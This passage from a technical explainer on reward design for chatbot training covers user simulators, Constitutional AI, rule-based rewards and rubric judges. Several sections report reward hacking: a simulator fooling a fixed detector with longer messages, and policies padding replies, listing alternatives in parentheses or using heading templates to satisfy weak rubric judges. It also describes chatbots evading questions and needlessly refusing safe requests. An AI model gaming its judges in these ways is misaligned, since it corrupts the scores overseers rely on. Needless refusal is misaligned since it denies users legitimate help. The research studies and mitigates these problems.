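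One reward was *coverage*, the share of the task's details that the simulated user had mentioned. A simulator can get the maximum score by reciting its instructions, which real users don't have. Gul and colleagues gave the simulator only a general description of the task and gave the judge the detailed list, so paraphrasing the description earned a low score.

The reward for sounding natural was easier to exploit. It came from a detector, a small network trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, like the classifier Li and colleagues used as a reward in 2017. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had learned to fool a fixed detector by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Retraining the detector every 25 steps prevented this. In the table, a conversation counts as natural if at least one of three separate detectors classifies it as real. To count as usable, it must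 also cover at least 80% of the task, end properly and avoid basic errors.

| Simulator | Passed as natural | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Rewards, but none for naturalness | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Language model's rating of naturalness | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Fixed detector | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Retrained detector | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 100% | 80.2% |

A poor reward for naturalness was worse than none. Even the successful version looked less natural than the imitation-only simulator on the strictest test, which used a new detector trained to recognise the specific simulator being tested. On average, the detector gave conversations from the imitation-only simulator a 25% probability of being real, compared with 9% after reward training and 96% for real users. Reward training clearly helped the simulator explain its task, but it may also have introduced new patterns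 that a specialised detector can spot.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a language model to judge which of two messages a real user had written. It rated each pair from 1 (clearly the real message) to 7 (clearly the simulated one), but they stopped increasing the reward at 5 because a simulated message that seems much more human than the real one is probably exploiting the judge, as had happened in early runs. In chat, people still picked the simulated message as the real one 57% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

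Phan and colleagues instead trained their simulator to reproduce 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify. Assistants trained with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than those trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator. This is weaker evidence than Suh and colleagues' test with real people.

Even a realistic simulator can become unreliable during training, because the assistant may steer conversations into situations missing from the simulator's data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. This limits the errors, but an assistant trained to look only one or two turns ahead may never learn a strategy whose benefits come later. They also suggest collecting new conversations with people as the assistant changes, which would bring back some of the cost that simulation was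 meant to avoid.

Conversation-level rewards seem to reduce short-sightedness. They can favour a useful question over a premature answer, and Suh and colleagues' better simulator produced an assistant that people preferred. But much of the proxy problem moves into the simulator, and the final score is still a proxy. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an automatic check of the customer database decided whether a task had succeeded. People judged 71% of the tasks it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A score based on engagement could reward flattery, since flattery can bring people back. Baldo and colleagues found with their simulated patients that training on longer conversations does not by itself remove bad habits.

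### Which turn deserves the credit

A ten-turn conversation may get a high score because of its opening question, or because a good eighth reply made up for a poor start. The simplest training method compares the conversation's score with the average and uses the difference to weight the update for every turn equally. If all ten turns contribute equally and independently to the variation in scores, each accounts for only a tenth of it, so the effect of any one reply is hard to detect.

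Trying several replies from the same point would give a clearer answer, but *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, points out that the number of conversations grows exponentially. Four alternatives at each of ten turns make more than a million conversations. Li and colleagues kept their simulations short in 2016 for the same reason. Wu and colleagues avoid this growth by sampling a few short continuations from each reply, but their method ignores anything that happens later.

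Another approach is to train a second network, called a *critic*, to predict the final score from any point in the conversation. If the prediction rises from 5 to 7 after a reply and the user's response to it, the reply gets credit for the 2 points. The critic's errors can build up over a long conversation, so *MICA* doesn't use one. Instead, it combines the reward for each turn with the total of the rewards from that turn onwards. *VETTA* (2026) uses a critic that makes separate predictions for whole turns and for single tokens, because a helpful reply can still contain a bad choice of words.

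Chen and colleagues had real conversations to compare with when they trained their simulated customer. They matched each simulated conversation to a real one by how interested the customer seemed at each point, then adjusted the push for each turn:

push = A × [1 − λ × sign(A) × tanh(γ × c)]

*A* is the conversation's score relative to the average, and *c* measures how far this turn and later ones strayed from the real customer's path. γ sets how sensitive the adjustment is to *c*, and λ, which is at most 1, sets the adjustment's maximum size. With λ at 0.5, a turn that starts a long departure from that path gets as little as half the usual reinforcement in an above-average conversation and up to one and a half times the usual discouragement in a below-average one.

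The other speaker's response can also show which turn went wrong. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, gave a language model finished conversations about mental health or charitable donations and had it suggest better replies at earlier points. Nobody had responded to these new replies, so another model wrote the rest of each conversation. Language models without further training were too agreeable for this, so they trained one on the original conversations, and a second on only the least successful quarter, to play people who are hard to persuade. Chatbots trained on the revised conversations did better with people than chatbots built by existing methods.

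## The return of written criteria

The language model that compared Shani and colleagues' lessons worked from a list of written criteria. In 2016, nobody could train a chatbot on such a list unless a person read every reply or a researcher found a formula to stand in for each item. By 2022, language models could read a reply and judge, with some errors, whether it met a criterion in ordinary English. Developers now use written criteria in four main ways:

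- They write general principles, and a language model uses these to choose between replies. A preference model then learns from the choices.
- They write rules about particular faults, and add the results to a preference model's score.
- They write a rubric for each task, or have a language model write it, and another model checks every reply against it.
- They write a program that checks the reply, for example by running its code or counting its words.

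### Principles in place of raters

Anthropic's early chatbot often avoided difficult subjects with replies like "I can't answer that", because raters had rewarded such replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the raters' judgments of harm with 16 written principles. One favours the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. For each pair of replies to a provocative message, the program drew a principle at random and asked a language model which reply fitted it better. If the language model gave reply A a probability of 70%, the preference model learned to predict 70% rather than 100%.

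This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained one preference model on both. Before reinforcement learning began, they had already made the chatbot criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies according to the principles, then trained it to imitate the rewritten versions.

Raters found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human comparisons and about as helpful, and it almost never evaded a question. But the test favoured it, because the researchers told these raters to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasion, while the other chatbot had learned from older comparisons made without that instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the better instruction rather than from replacing raters with a model.

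The new chatbot also got worse with too much training, becoming harsh or adding stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative messages. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. If people had judged harm instead, they would have had to collect new comparisons.

### Rules added to a preference score

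A general principle leaves the language model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used narrower statements, for example that a reply contains a short apology, refuses the request or criticises the user. Sparrow's developers had needed raters' reports to train a model of its rules. Here a language model applied the statements directly, by estimating the probability that each one was true. The reward is

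R = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability based on the statements, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each request, from ideal to unacceptable. They then minimised, for each pair of better and worse replies,

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

If the better reply scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero only when the better reply scores at least 1 point higher. Fitting about twenty weights for each type of request takes a few minutes on a laptop.

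The researchers then judged replies from three chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written them:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance between avoiding unsafe replies and avoiding needless refusals, but the human comparisons gave the safest chatbot. A developer who considers one unsafe reply worse than several needless refusals might still choose the human comparisons.

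The first chatbot trained on the human safety data refused every safe request in the test. Raters had seldom included a needless refusal among the replies they ranked, so the preference model was trained on few examples of such refusals ranking below other replies. Mu and colleagues discovered this only after a full training run, and repaired the data by inserting refusals by hand. Rules also need testing and rewording, but a corrected rule applies to all the data at once. Rules need a capable judge too, since the largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

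### A rubric for each message

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One version of the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the judge answers yes to a criterion and 0 if it answers no. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls are worded so that "yes" is the good answer, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

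The same method works for the earlier example, in which the chatbot says "I work at the hospital" and the other speaker asks "Do you like it there?" The replies are again A, "I like working at the hospital"; B, "Mostly, but the nights are long. Where do you work?"; and C, "My brother bought a boat. Can you swim?" The criteria and verdicts are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
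| Answers the question | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Gives a reason or detail about the job | 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| Avoids an abrupt change of subject | 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| Gives the other speaker something to respond to | 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| Total weight of the yes answers | 2.9 possible | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Training then subtracts the average of 0.59, which leaves +0.07 for A, +0.41 for B and −0.48 for C, which the 2016 reward had ranked first.

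These criteria largely overlap with ease of answering, information flow and coherence. But cosine similarity measures only how closely two vectors align, so C scored higher for being unrelated to the speaker's previous line. A language model can detect that a boat is irrelevant to whether someone likes their job. Given the whole conversation, it can also detect when a reply contradicts something the speaker said ten turns earlier or repeats an old point in new words.

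Neither reward measures qualities its author left out. A reply that began like B and then asked four more questions would also score 1.00. No criterion checks whether the chatbot really works at a hospital, and the 2016 formulas didn't check this either. The rubric also accounts for less of the later conversation than the 2016 system, which added up rewards over several turns.

A rubric can cover a whole conversation, though. In *MUSE*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on three criteria: whether each turn sounds human, fits the assigned character and follows from the conversation. They found general-purpose language models expensive and unstable as judges, so they trained a dedicated judge on experts' scores and reasons. It scores each turn 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is the average across turns. One absurd turn in an otherwise perfect ten-turn conversation therefore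 lowers the reward by only 0.1.

Gunjal and colleagues treat a check by a program, such as whether an answer matches the known one, as a rubric with a single criterion. In chat, a program can check a word limit or a required phrase. Flattery in a reply doesn't affect the result of these checks, but they can't measure whether the reply is tactful.

The best rubric method scored 35.9% on a test of medical conversations. Its judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up separate verdicts. Training on a language model's marks from 1 to 10 gave 23.9% without a reference answer and 31.7% with one. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well. None of these comparisons involved a preference model.

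### Rubrics against preference models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made that comparison. They had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests, and trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on either checklist scores or the scores of a preference model. These are four of their five benchmarks:

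| Benchmark | Before | Checklists | Preference model, 27 billion parameters | Preference model, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench: requests with every requirement met | 71.4% | 75.3% | 69.5% | 70.4% |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1% | 84.1% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Arena-Hard: wins on general requests | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 50.8% |
| AlpacaEval: wins on general requests, corrected for length | 36.2% | 37.1% | 41.5% | 38.1% |

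Only checklists improved the chatbot's scores on all five benchmarks. Both preference models lowered its average score on the benchmark that tests formatting instructions. But the paper's title overstates the result. FollowBench and InFoBench count how many listed requirements a reply meets, which suits a chatbot trained on checklists. The larger preference model did better than checklists on both tests of general requests, and the difference was clear on AlpacaEval.

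The checklist judge had 72 billion parameters, far more than either preference model. But size doesn't explain everything, because training on the same judge's scores without a checklist lowered the FollowBench result to 70.3%.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether checklists resist gaming. Viswanathan and colleagues scored two replies from the starting model for each request and used direct preference training on the pairs, so the policy never searched for replies that fooled the judge. Even then, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself, and the researchers added to every checklist a criterion requiring a direct response. They had also left out conversations longer than two turns, so the results may not hold for longer ones.

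### Fooling the judge

Reinforcement learning gives a policy many more chances to find a judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often policies did this in medicine and science. They trained one set of models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with a stronger judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that three leading models all rejected.

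With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the right point, or made a related point instead.

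Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger judges. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write replies, and calculated how likely it was to write the same replies without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same point as the scores from the stronger judges, while the weaker judge's score kept rising.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) got a more extreme result with everyday conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next. A judge of the same size scored each prediction on whether it was similar in meaning to the real reply and included all the relevant information. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but when people compared 100 replies with the real ones, the models trained on those scores won none of the comparisons.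 The starting model won 36.5%, and a model trained to imitate human replies won 47.25%.

The trained models wrote very long replies, confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless clarifying questions and repeated recent lines word for word. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses, presumably because this improved the chance that one would match. Gandhi and colleagues used filters to block some of the simpler exploits and added a reward term for length, but this led to others.

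These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. A better judge would probably have helped, but some criteria were hard even for Opus 4.5. Its scores correlated with people's at only 0.35 for style and 0.34 for the intention behind a reply. The researchers dropped both criteria, so the remaining reward measured a reply's content and largely ignored how a person would phrase it.

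### Satisfying the rubric with worse answers

A perfectly accurate judge can still reward a bad reply if the rubric omits something. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three leading models compare replies from before and after training with the stronger judge. In medicine, the models preferred the trained policy's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's reply on 78.4% when they didn't.

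On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore gain more by adding material than by checking it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the balance of the rubrics to test this explanation, and no people judged the replies.

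Adding more criteria about faults may not be enough to improve scores. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without their pitfall criteria. They suggest that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for a remedy that does not change a rubric's wording. In their science experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, even though the training judge continued to reward the policy. Late in training, its replies were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the maximum length. Many rubrics contained general criteria such as "well-organized", so one template could earn credit on many questions.

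Yang and colleagues remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. All replies to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose one reply beats the average by 0.8 on one criterion, and another beats it by 0.2 on each of four, all with equal weight. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both replies are ahead by 0.4 on average. But the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so a trick that satisfies one criterion gets a less consistent reward. They offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

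Removing about half the criteria at each step reduced the drop in the stronger judge's score from 21.5 points to 16.4. Removing similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a duplicate often remains and rewards the same trick. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none.

Other researchers work on the rubric or the judge directly. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge so they could identify when a policy began to exploit them.

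### What can be read and what can't be written

Written criteria are easier to inspect than preferences because anyone can read a list of 16 principles and object to one of them. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of human comparisons, even when developers publish them.

This advantage shrinks when a language model writes a rubric for every question. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics contain about 155,000 criteria, which nobody is likely to read in full. A sample question from their science set asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". Its rubric gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, so a reply that pointed out the mistake might lose marks. A similar error in a preference model would have no sentence to correct. Someone can spot and correct this one in seconds, but only if they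 read the rubric.

Preferences, however, can reflect qualities that nobody has managed to define. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay. Even experts with a shared rubric may apply it differently. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' replies with the same rubric.

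Many systems therefore combine written rules with a preference model. Baldo and colleagues kept a preference model as the main reward and added written penalties as unwanted behaviours appeared. Mu and colleagues used rules for faults that are easy to recognise, such as needless refusals, and the preference score for other qualities. When they used only the rules for safety-related requests, without the preference score, needless refusals became slightly more common. Adding the rules to a preference model that favoured refusals reduced needless refusals by 16%.

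Programs and language models also work well together as checkers. On FollowBench, Viswanathan and colleagues' chatbot met every requirement in 73.6% of requests when only programs checked the lists, 73.8% when only the language model did, and 75.3% when both did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a similar result for mixing checkable problems with open-ended questions scored by rubrics.

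A combined reward still needs suitable weights. If a rule's weight is too low, a high preference score can outweigh a serious fault, and if it is too high, the policy may follow the rule and neglect everything else. Mu and colleagues could fit their weights to replies whose ranking was already known, and about 300 requests of each type, with four replies each, were enough.
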